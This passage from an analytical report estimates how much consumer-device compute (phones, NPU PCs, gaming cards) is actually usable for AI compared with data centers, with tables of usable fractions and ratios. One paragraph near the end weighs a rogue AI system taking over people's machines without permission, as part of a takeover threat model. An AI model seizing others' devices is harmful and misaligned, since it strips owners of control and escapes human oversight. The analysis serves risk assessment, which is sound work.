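Neither run kept up with the earlier growth rate of 20-fold a year. At that rate, decentralized runs would have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026. Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, which is no more than the largest runs Epoch AI had already counted.

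Large companies benefit from the same methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In simulations with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198. The lower figure is still 14 times the upload speed of a typical home.

### From nominal to usable compute

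The usable share *u* is the product of five fractions:

*u* = *m* × *s* × *i* × *r* × *e*,

where *m* is the part of the pool with enough memory for the task, *s* the part that is switched on, *i* the part of that which is idle, *r* the part that the user can reach, and *e* the efficiency of joint work. For separate copies, *e* is 1. For joint training, Agora's 63 percent is the best available figure.

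The next table shows the first three fractions for a modest task, running copies of a model with 8 billion weights stored at 4 bits each.

| | Phones | PCs with an NPU | Gaming cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal compute, millions of H100e | 24 | 3.8 | 14 |
| Enough memory | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Switched on (for phones, on a charger) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Idle | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| What remains, millions of H100e | 2.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

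Most of these percentages are assumptions. The 25 percent for gaming cards has some support, since Steam's record of 41 million people online at once is about a quarter of the 165 million PCs in the earlier count. For phones, 25 percent means six hours of computing a night while charging, because few owners would accept a hot phone and a flat battery during the day. Half of the phones have enough memory to hold 4 GB of weights and still leave room for the owner's apps.

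About 5.6 million H100e remain, or 13 percent of the pool. This raises the ratio of data-center compute to device compute from 1.2 to 9. The ratio is about 8 when measured by memory bandwidth. Applying the same fractions to the central scenario for 2030 raises its ratio from 3.2 to about 26.

These figures still assume that every owner agrees to take part. Folding@home's peak of about 280,000 GPUs gives a rough idea of how many a popular cause can attract. If a quarter of the 143 million gaming cards are switched on and 70 percent of those are idle, about 25 million are available at any moment, and Folding@home's peak equals about 1 percent of that. Kryś and colleagues caution that Folding@home's work was very different from AI, so its peak is a guide to how many machines might take part but not to how fast they would run AI.

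Even if owners agree to share their devices, that may not be enough to put them to use. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) points out that even universities and companies with spare GPUs keep them behind firewalls and run incompatible software.

The next table adds two harder tasks. The figure for copies of a dense 30-billion-weight model includes the 1.2 million H100e in cards with at least 24 GB, plus a fifth of the NPU compute, the share assumed to be in PCs with enough memory. The figure for joint training is based on the assumption that a tenth of those cards are in PCs that meet Agora's other entry requirements (80 GB of main memory, a download speed of 200 megabits a second and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds). Each ratio is the 50 million H100e that data-center operators have bought, divided by the device figure.

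| Task | H100e if every owner agreed | Ratio | H100e if 1% agreed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal total, no discount | 42 million | 1.2 | | |
| Copies of an 8-billion-weight model | 5.6 million | 9 | 56,000 | 900 |
| Copies of a 30-billion-weight model | 300,000 | 160 | 3,000 | 16,000 |
| Joint training on Agora's terms | 13,000 | 3,800 | 130 | 380,000 |

The result depends heavily on which models people want to run. If cards with 16 to 20 GB of memory also count for the 30-billion-weight task, the usable compute more than triples to about 1 million H100e, and the ratio falls from 160 to about 50. Mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen4-35B-A3B make that plausible. A better model design could therefore add more usable compute within months than several years of hardware sales would.

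Data centers don't use all their computing power either. Only about 31 to 39 million of their 50 million H100e are running, which lowers the ratio of data center to consumer computing power from 9 to between 5.5 and 7. Those chips are also already in use for their owners' work and customers. But the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025 is about 30 times what a volunteer project with 1 percent of device owners could gather for the easiest task in the table.

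The pool is nominally 46 percent of world compute, but the usable share is 6 percent if the task needs only a small model and 0.3 percent if it needs a model with 30 billion weights. A rogue system that took over people's machines without permission would face the same limits of memory and idle time, and would lose machines whenever their owners noticed. No good evidence exists on what fraction it could hold, so the figures that assume every owner agrees are the safer upper limit.

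These discounts weaken the absolute-amount argument much less. Byrnes thought that one PC with an RTX 4090 might eventually run a human-level AI. About 820,000 machines with cards of that size are switched on and idle at any moment, so if Byrnes is right, 1 percent of them could run about 8,000 such systems. But if each system needs about 300 H100e, the Metaculus median, the 13,000 H100e suited to joint work would support about 40 systems with every owner's agreement, and the 130 H100e from 1 percent of owners could not run one.
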